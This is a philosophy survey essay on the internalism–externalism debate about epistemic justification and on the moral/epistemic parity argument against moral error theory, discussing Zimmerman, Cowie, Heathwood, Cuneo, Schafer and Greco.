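In *The Internalist Conception of Justification* (1980), Goldman compared principles for guiding belief with principles for guiding action, but doubted that the analogy was perfect, because actions are voluntary. If Alston is right that we lack voluntary control over our beliefs, moral arguments about duty and blame can't support internalism about belief, even if they support internalism about action. This wouldn't weaken the position of internalists who rely on evidence or rationality, since we can call a belief irrational without saying the believer could have chosen a different one.

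Zimmerman thinks that we have rights against others' imposing *risks* on us, but not against their harming us as such. Littlejohn notes that this apparently implies that someone who injures a stranger owes no compensation if the action wasn't risky from the agent's own point of view. Many people will find that implausible, because the stranger's injury is the same whatever the agent knew. Such injuries give us a reason to take an external view of the action. This reason for externalism is weaker in epistemology, because false beliefs seldom have victims until someone acts on them.

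### Two senses of "justified"

In 1939, W. D. Ross wrote that distinguishing objective from subjective rightness was important as "tending to reconcile what might otherwise seem irreconcilable differences of opinion". We might say that Jill objectively ought to prescribe B but subjectively ought to prescribe A. Similarly, the deceived thinker objectively ought not to believe in the trees she seems to see, but subjectively ought to. *Reliability and Two Kinds of Epistemic Justification* applies this idea to the dispute about belief. Internalists are interested in a subjective kind of justification and externalists in an objective kind, so Cohen's example of the deceived thinker doesn't refute externalism.

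Zimmerman quotes Ross in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008) but thinks Ross was mistaken. If "ought" had one meaning when Jill used it and another when her well-informed colleague did, they could both be right and would not be disagreeing. But they do seem to disagree, and Jill wants to know which drug to prescribe, not which drug she ought to prescribe in each sense of the word.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows the names "dividers" and "debaters" for the two sides. Dividers accept both senses of "ought", while debaters think that only one matters or that one matters more. Richard Feldman, for example, argued in 1988 that only one sense is relevant to epistemology, and that in this sense we ought to fit our beliefs to the evidence. A divider can still have a real disagreement with him about whether objective rules of belief also matter.

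Even if both senses of "ought" are legitimate, it doesn't follow that there are two senses of "justified". Suppose Jill guesses, prescribes B and cures John. She has done what she objectively ought to do, but hardly anyone would call her justified in doing it. Nor is someone justified in believing that the coin landed heads just because it did. Externalists who want an objective kind of justification therefore have to say what it requires besides getting things right, and most add a reliable process or an adequate ground. This returns them to their original dispute with internalists, over whether someone who has a sensible perspective but doesn't meet this further condition is justified or only excused.

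## What theories of moral facts and of epistemic facts imply for each other

In "Meta-Ethics and Meta-Epistemology" (1978), Alston compared theories of moral judgement with theories of epistemic judgement. Philosophers have since tried to use claims about epistemic facts to defend the existence of moral facts. Some have also asked whether a theory of what epistemic judgements are could settle the dispute over internalism.

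### The parity argument

Moral error theorists think our moral judgements are systematically mistaken, as astrologers' judgements are. Suppose a woman sees a stranger being gratuitously cruel and judges that he ought not to be. She assumes he has a reason not to be cruel, even if he enjoys cruelty and local custom allows it. Philosophers call such a reason *categorical*, meaning that a person has it whatever they want. Error theorists say that moral judgements presuppose categorical reasons and that there are none. J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, thought such reasons would be too "queer", or unlike anything else in the universe, to exist.

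Opponents answer by pointing to belief. A traveller who reads that his train leaves at 9.15 has a reason to believe that it does, whether or not he wants to believe it. Zhou and Borchert (2023), in *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument*, set out the argument like this:

1. Epistemic reasons are categorical.
2. There are epistemic reasons.
3. So there are categorical reasons.

If this is right, nobody can dismiss moral reasons merely because they would be categorical. Arguments of this type are known as "companions in guilt" arguments, because they try to show that something respectable has the same supposed fault as morality. Cowie's survey *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics* points out that they don't explain how there can be moral facts, or where exactly the case against such facts goes wrong. A committed error theorist can also accept the parallel and give up epistemic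 reasons as well.

Terence Cuneo argued in *The Normative Web* (2007) that this would have unacceptable consequences. Cowie (2015), in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists*, lists three that Cuneo draws. There would be no epistemic reason to believe anything, including the error theory. No belief would be justified, rational or warranted. And no argument could be valid, since, on Cuneo's view, the premises of a valid argument normally give evidence for its conclusion. Rach Cosker-Rowland added in 2013 that if knowledge requires justification, nobody would know anything. Internalists and externalists would also have nothing to dispute, since neither traveller would be justified in believing that there is a 9.15 train.

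### Whether epistemic reasons are a special case

Cowie first attacked the argument in 2014. He granted that epistemic reasons are categorical and that we have to accept them because denying them is self-defeating. Denying moral reasons is not self-defeating, so he thought we could still reject them. He compared this with the argument that we should believe in numbers because science can't do without them. Some philosophers who distrust abstract objects accept numbers for this reason, without concluding that every other supposed abstract object exists.

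Zhou and Borchert reply with a story about ghosts. A woman believes in neither ghosts nor ghouls because she thinks nothing spooky exists. Then scientists discover that their best theories need ghosts, and she accepts ghosts. She can no longer reject ghouls just for being spooky. She could still reject them because science doesn't need them, but Cowie has no comparable principle that is plausible. He would have to say that we should disbelieve in anything whose existence we can deny without defeating ourselves, which would rule out trains and nearly everything else.

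A defender of Cowie might say that being categorical is evidence against a supposed reason, but that other evidence can outweigh it. Similarly, being magical might be evidence against a creature's existence, yet someone who meets a ghoul needn't start believing in vampires. Zhou and Borchert object that the reasoning about ghouls makes sense only because magical beings might be rare, and that it makes no sense to call categorical reasons rare. I don't find this objection decisive as they state it.

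 A person can be doubtful about each supposed kind of categorical reason without having any view about how common such reasons are.

Cosker-Rowland (2015), in *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, closes this gap by arguing that moral and epistemic reasons stand in the same basic relation to what they support. They differ only in that moral reasons support actions and epistemic reasons support beliefs. If so, someone who already accepts epistemic reasons can add moral ones without adding a new kind of thing to the world. A preference for fewer things of the same kind is weak, and Cosker-Rowland thinks the drawback of declaring all moral talk mistaken easily outweighs it.

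In Cosker-Rowland's illustration, a father returns from a remote island and finds that his small daughter can answer every question about it, though he somehow knows that nothing explains her success. He should still doubt fortune-tellers and faith healers, but he no longer has a reason to expect her to get the next question about the island wrong.

So we need to know whether moral reasons are like the next question about the island or like fortune-telling. Cosker-Rowland's evidence that the relation is the same is partly linguistic. We can use "is a reason" just once to say that the fact that a girl is drowning is a reason to believe she needs help and to help her, whereas we couldn't use "bank" just once to mean both a river bank and a bank that lends money. This fits Dancy's view of favouring, but the grammar shows only that we talk as if there were one relation, and an error theorist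 already thinks our moral talk is misleading.

### Whether we can state epistemic facts in other terms

In *Epistemic Reductionism and the Moral-Epistemic Disparity*, Chris Heathwood (2018) argues that moral and epistemic facts are not alike, because we can state only the epistemic ones in wholly non-normative language. He is a moral realist and regrets this result, because it means he cannot use the parity argument.

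Heathwood relies on G. E. Moore's open question argument, published in 1903. Suppose a hedonist, who thinks that pleasure alone is good in itself, meets someone who thinks that malicious pleasure has no value. The hedonist must think this person is wrong, but needn't think he misunderstands the word "good". By contrast, someone who thinks a man isn't an uncle because his sister has only daughters doesn't know what an uncle is. So even if hedonists are right about which things are good, "good in itself" doesn't mean the same as "pleasant".

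Heathwood then tries a simple analysis, on which a claim is reasonable for a person to believe if and only if it is likely to be true given her evidence. A woman sees wet streets and says that, given everything she knows, it very probably rained, but that it wouldn't be reasonable for her to believe it did. Heathwood thinks she sounds like the person confused about uncles. Her remark makes sense only if "reasonable" means something like "prudent", as it might in Pascal's argument for believing in God.

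Cosker-Rowland had offered a counterexample to a similar analysis, on which a reason to believe something is whatever makes it more probable. A healthy man's being in his office today makes it more probable that he will die there today, but it hardly seems a reason to believe that he will. Heathwood answers that it is a very weak reason. Someone who irrationally expects the man to die in his office is even more irrational if they know that he is at home. Heathwood adds that it doesn't matter if this analysis fails, because we can ask of any improved version whether a person who rejected it would be wrong or merely confused, and Heathwood expects the same answer.

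Cuneo and Christos Kyriacou defend the parity argument in *Defending the Moral/Epistemic Parity*, arguing that epistemic concepts are much harder to analyse than Heathwood thinks. In an example that Heathwood discusses, you seem to see a table, having walked past a small placard saying that you are about to see a realistic painting of one. You didn't notice the placard. Cuneo and Kyriacou think that your belief that there is a table is reasonable but improbable on the available evidence. They suggest that the analysis should mention only the evidence you *ought* to take into account, which would make the analysis normative again. Heathwood replies that the placard isn't part of your evidence, whether evidence is what you know, as Williamson thinks, or what you are currently aware of, as Richard Feldman has held. He leaves the choice between these two views to epistemologists.

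That choice, however, is a large part of the dispute between internalists and externalists. If evidence is what people are aware of, a deceived thinker may have the same evidence as we do, but if it is what they know, she has much less. If Feldman is right, Heathwood would have to say that externalists who deny that she is justified don't understand the word "justified". This is hard to believe, since they seem to disagree with Feldman as the hedonist's opponent disagrees with the hedonist. Alston, who came to think that epistemologists use "justified" for several different things, might have accepted that conclusion, but most people on either side would not. Heathwood's test works well for the link between being reasonable and being probable on the evidence, but much less well for the question of what evidence a person has.

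Probability causes a similar difficulty. It can't be the objective chance of an event, because someone with every reason to think a coin is fair shouldn't expect ten tails in a row, even if both sides are in fact tails. Cuneo and Kyriacou think the only suitable alternative is itself normative, perhaps because it depends on how confident an ideal thinker would be. Heathwood compares probability on someone's evidence with what follows logically from someone's beliefs. What follows depends on which beliefs the person has, but is otherwise objective and has nothing to do with what anyone ought to think. Cowie's survey raises the further problem of how probable a claim must be before it is reasonable to believe. If the answer is "probable enough for belief to be permissible", the analysis is again normative.

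### Cowie's dilemma

In his 2015 paper, Cowie argues that the parity argument fails whether or not Heathwood is right. Error theorists can agree that a departure board makes it likely that a train leaves at 8.25. They deny only that this gives anyone a categorical reason to believe it. To force them to accept such reasons, a defender of parity has to say that having evidence for something just *is* having a categorical reason to believe it. Cowie then presents a dilemma:

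1. If epistemic reasons are not simply relations of evidential support, error theorists can accept the evidence and deny the reasons.
2. If they are simply relations of evidential support, we can explain them in terms of probability. They are then not mysterious in the way that moral reasons are supposed to be, and the parity fails.

Cowie thinks evidence and normative reasons are different. Someone may have evidence for a claim about a matter so trivial that having a true belief about it would serve no purpose. The evidence counts in favour of the claim's truth, but Cowie doubts that it counts in favour of believing the claim. Perhaps epistemic reasons are like reasons in chess. The rules may favour moving the queen, but that gives nobody a genuine reason to move it unless there is a reason to play.

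A defender of parity can resist the first half of the dilemma by giving up the aim of persuading error theorists. Someone prepared to deny that torture is wrong will not mind denying that there are reasons to believe what timetables list, but an argument can be sound even if its target rejects a premise. Error theorists may also have to deny more than these reasons. Some philosophers think that beliefs by their nature ought to be true. If they are right, and there are no facts about what people ought to believe, it is doubtful that there are any beliefs.

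The second half of the dilemma raises the question of why we couldn't reduce moral reasons too. Cowie suggests that people may be unable to act without a desire, although they can form beliefs without one. If a reason must be able to motivate, then categorical reasons for action face a problem that categorical reasons for belief don't. He also suggests that belief aims at truth, and that this aim might explain epistemic reasons, whereas action has no aim that would explain moral ones. These suggestions are reasonable, but the first relies on a view of motivation that many moral realists reject. Cowie accepts that anyone who rejects it is arguing with the error theorist directly, without help from epistemology.

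### Replies to other error theorists

Jonas Olson, another error theorist, has tried to explain epistemic reasons through people's goals. Zhou and Borchert object that even goals need something to connect them with reasons. Suppose a student wants to pass a logic exam but watches television instead of reading the textbook. If her reason to read consists only of her desire and the fact that reading would help, we can say that she didn't want to pass badly enough or didn't realise that reading would help, but Zhou and Borchert think we could never call her irrational. For that we need the further idea that her goal *favours* reading, and this relation is as hard to reduce as the one in moral reasons.

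Olson has also suggested that epistemic reasons depend on rules that lead to true beliefs. Zhou and Borchert respond by imagining friends at a party who consult a Ouija board. The board gets most questions wrong and then gives them lottery numbers. They hold that anyone who believes these numbers will win is irrational, even if the board has a magical and perfectly reliable connection with the lottery. They also cite BonJour's clairvoyant as evidence that leading to the truth is not sufficient for justification, and the deceived thinker as evidence that it is not necessary.

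An argument about whether epistemic facts are reducible therefore depends on internalist verdicts about cases. Zhou and Borchert acknowledge in a note that externalists will disagree, but reply that many externalists take reliability to *ground* the fact that someone has a reason, not to be identical to it. This distinction is fair, and it means that externalism doesn't imply reduction. But someone who, like Goldman, wants to explain justification without evaluative terms may see no need for a further fact about reasons, and the Ouija board case won't persuade anyone willing to revise their verdict about Norman.

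In 2018, Olson proposed that epistemic reasons derive from the function of belief, which is to help us find our way about by carrying correct information. Zhou and Borchert reply that morality might have a function too. David Copp, for example, thinks that moral rules help people cope with the problems of living together. If a function is enough to produce epistemic reasons, it may be enough to produce moral ones, and Olson would have no good reason to remain an error theorist. *Why Epistemic Reductionism Won't Save the Moral Error Theorist* similarly argues that epistemic claims have the same authority as moral claims, which Olson thinks no reduction can capture.

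Bart Streumer accepts both error theories but argues that we can't believe them. If we understood them, he argues, we would have to think there is no reason to believe them, and nobody can believe something while thinking there is no reason to believe it. He uses this to explain why the theories seem so incredible. Zhou and Borchert doubt that such a combination is impossible. A sceptical argument might convince a student that she has no reason to believe anything, and she might still believe that she has hands. They also think we can be more confident that a person in pain has reason to believe she is in pain than we can be in any philosophical argument to the contrary.

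The parity argument works against people who object to moral reasons only because such reasons would be categorical. These people must either reject epistemic reasons as well or find a reduction that works for belief but not for action, and both are difficult. The argument does not answer someone who doubts moral reasons because they would have to motivate us, or because people disagree so much about morality.

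### Whether a theory of epistemic judgement can support internalism

Many philosophers think that a theory of what moral judgements are leaves open which actions are right. Expressivists, for instance, hold that to judge an action wrong is to have an attitude towards it, such as a disposition to feel guilty for doing it. People could in principle have this attitude towards anything, even stepping on cracks in the pavement, so expressivism doesn't seem to commit anyone to a view about whether that is wrong. Greco argues in *Is Epistemology Autonomous?* that the same isn't entirely true of epistemology.

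Greco starts from the idea that judging that one ought to believe something involves being disposed to believe it. This resembles the thesis that moral judgements motivate, but Greco finds the claim about belief more plausible, because the amoralist is easier to imagine than someone who sincerely accepts that the evidence supports a claim and has no tendency to believe it. A mother may resist believing that her son has committed a terrible crime, but if she admits that the evidence proves it, she is also at least somewhat disposed to believe it.

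Reliabilists tend to allow that a person can be justified in believing that she ought to believe something, perhaps because a trustworthy expert told her so, even though she ought not to believe it. If Greco is right about motivation, and nothing else interferes, she will either make the judgement she ought to make and form a belief she ought not to have, or avoid the belief by failing to make the judgement. Greco doesn't think such dilemmas are impossible, but anyone who separates the two levels has to accept them.

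Karl Schafer used a related idea to argue for internalism in 2014, and revised the argument in *Epistemic Planning, Epistemic Internalism, and Luminosity* (2017). He imagines that we are designing a creature that can regulate how it forms beliefs. We would give it the ability to make plans of the form "in situation C, believe P", and a language for sharing these plans with others. Schafer thinks that our judgements about what it is rational to believe serve much the same function. One needn't be an expressivist to accept this, because the judgements might have this function without *being* plans. Miriam Schoenfield's *Internalism without Luminosity* (2015) states internalism in similar terms, as the view that being justified depends on conforming to norms about what to believe in certain internal circumstances.

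A plan is pointless if it depends on a difference that the person carrying it out could never respond to. An example is the plan to believe what you see in normal conditions, but not what you seem to see when a demon is deceiving you. The demon's victim can't tell that she is a victim, so she could never follow the second half. If judgements of rationality work like plans, they shouldn't distinguish her from us, which is what internalists predict.

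Schoenfield objected that the argument needs a stronger principle than this. People sensibly plan to go to the shop if there is no milk in the fridge and stay at home if there is, although they will sometimes be wrong about the milk. So a plan can be rational even if we can't *always* detect the difference it mentions. Externalist plans can meet this lower standard. The traveller might plan to believe a timetable if it is current and not to believe it if it is out of date. He can't tell which it is in our example, but travellers often can.

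Schafer concedes that the weaker principle doesn't rule out such plans. He then considers the idea that if it is rational to plan to do something in a situation, it is rational to plan to do it in every more specific version of that situation. A plan to distrust your senses whenever they deceive you would then commit you to distrusting them when a demon deceives you, the plan that nobody could follow. But the idea is false as it stands. A woman can plan to help her neighbour if she has promised to, without planning to help him if she has promised to and he has released her from it.

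Schafer therefore limits it to plans with no unstated exceptions. For example, Diane plans to water the garden if it doesn't rain. If someone asks whether she will still water it when it hasn't rained but she believes it has, she will naturally say she wasn't planning for odd cases like that. Schafer concludes that plans about external facts are rational only if they leave out such cases. The traveller's plan about timetables can be rational, provided that it doesn't apply when a timetable is out of date and nothing shows that it is.

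This result is weaker than it may seem. If the plan doesn't cover the traveller with the old timetable, it doesn't require him either to give up his belief or to keep it, whereas internalists want to say that he is *as* justified as the other traveller. Schafer can add that any plan covering both travellers would have to treat them alike. But a plan has to guide the person in the situation, and we often judge other people's beliefs when we know more than they do. Schafer calls his internalism modest. He wants to show that *some* important kind of epistemic evaluation treats the deceived thinker as it treats us, and he allows that we may also evaluate beliefs in externalist ways.

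Greco draws a different lesson from the idea that epistemic judgements serve to guide belief. Suppose that an internalist and an externalist are each in Norman's position, with a belief about the President that seems to have come from nowhere. If they reflect on it, both will give it up. The externalist thinks that reliable clairvoyance would justify the belief, but has no reason to think that he is clairvoyant. If both hallucinate an apple without suspecting it, both will believe that the apple is there. To act on their disagreement, they would have to think something like "a reliable process produced my belief, but I don't believe that it did", which nobody can sensibly think.

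Greco then considers our judgements about other people. Once we know that Norman is reliable, internalists and externalists will both be willing to rely on what he says. Both will also keep trusting someone who once, while drugged, believed what he seemed to see. If the whole purpose of calling beliefs justified is to guide what we believe, it is unclear what the two sides disagree about. This supports Alston's suspicion that the dispute has no definite subject, though for a different reason than Alston's.

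Greco finds one reason to prefer internalism. If justification depends only on differences that people can detect, any further dispute about what justifies a belief will affect what someone would believe. Externalists, however, can agree about what to believe on seeing smoke but disagree about whether someone who hallucinates smoke should believe there is a fire. Neither answer could affect what anyone in that position does. Greco suspects that something similar may be true in ethics, where people who disagree about whether duties depend on the agent's information might still act the same way.

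Schafer and Greco both base their arguments mainly on the function of epistemic judgement, so someone who thinks it has other functions can resist those arguments. We call actions justified partly to decide who owes whom an apology or compensation, and these decisions come after the action and can't guide it. We may evaluate beliefs for similar purposes, for example when we ask whether a doctor's false belief excuses her mistake or shows that she made none. A realist can also hold that a question can have an answer without affecting anyone's beliefs. On that view, the deceived thinker either is or isn't justified, even if nobody in her position could use that fact.

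### Externalism and moral knowledge

Epistemology can also affect ethics. Daniel Star argues that philosophers who study moral knowledge should pay attention to the dispute between epistemic internalists and externalists. Most people seem to know that cruelty is wrong, but few could give a good argument for it or say why their moral convictions can be trusted. If knowledge requires justification, and justification requires access to the adequacy of one's grounds, then many of these people don't know that cruelty is wrong. An externalist can say that they do, as long as they came to believe it in a suitable way. A child who learned to recognise cruelty from sensible parents would then be like a child who sees a tree and has never wondered whether eyesight is reliable.

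This helps only if moral beliefs are reliable, and some moral realists can't easily explain how they could be. As Cowie points out in his survey, many realists think that moral facts don't cause anything in the natural world. Trees cause us to see them, but on this view the wrongness of cruelty doesn't cause anyone to believe that cruelty is wrong. Mathematics raises the same problem, since numbers don't seem to cause our beliefs about them either, and realists often use it as another companion in guilt. But the comparison at most makes it less likely that the problem is fatal, because it doesn't explain how either kind of belief comes to be reliable.

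The necessity of basic moral truths doesn't solve the problem. If cruelty is wrong in every possible situation, nobody could believe falsely that it is wrong, but Goldman's Humperdink example shows that a belief can be impossible to hold falsely and still be unjustified. A reliabilist therefore has to look at how the person formed the belief. Suppose a man accepts whatever his community teaches, which happens to include that cruelty is wrong. Believing what one's community teaches is not a very reliable way to learn about morality, since communities have taught terrible things, though believing what a *decent* community teaches is much more reliable. Whether he is justified depends on which of these descriptions we use, and reliabilists have no agreed rule for choosing.
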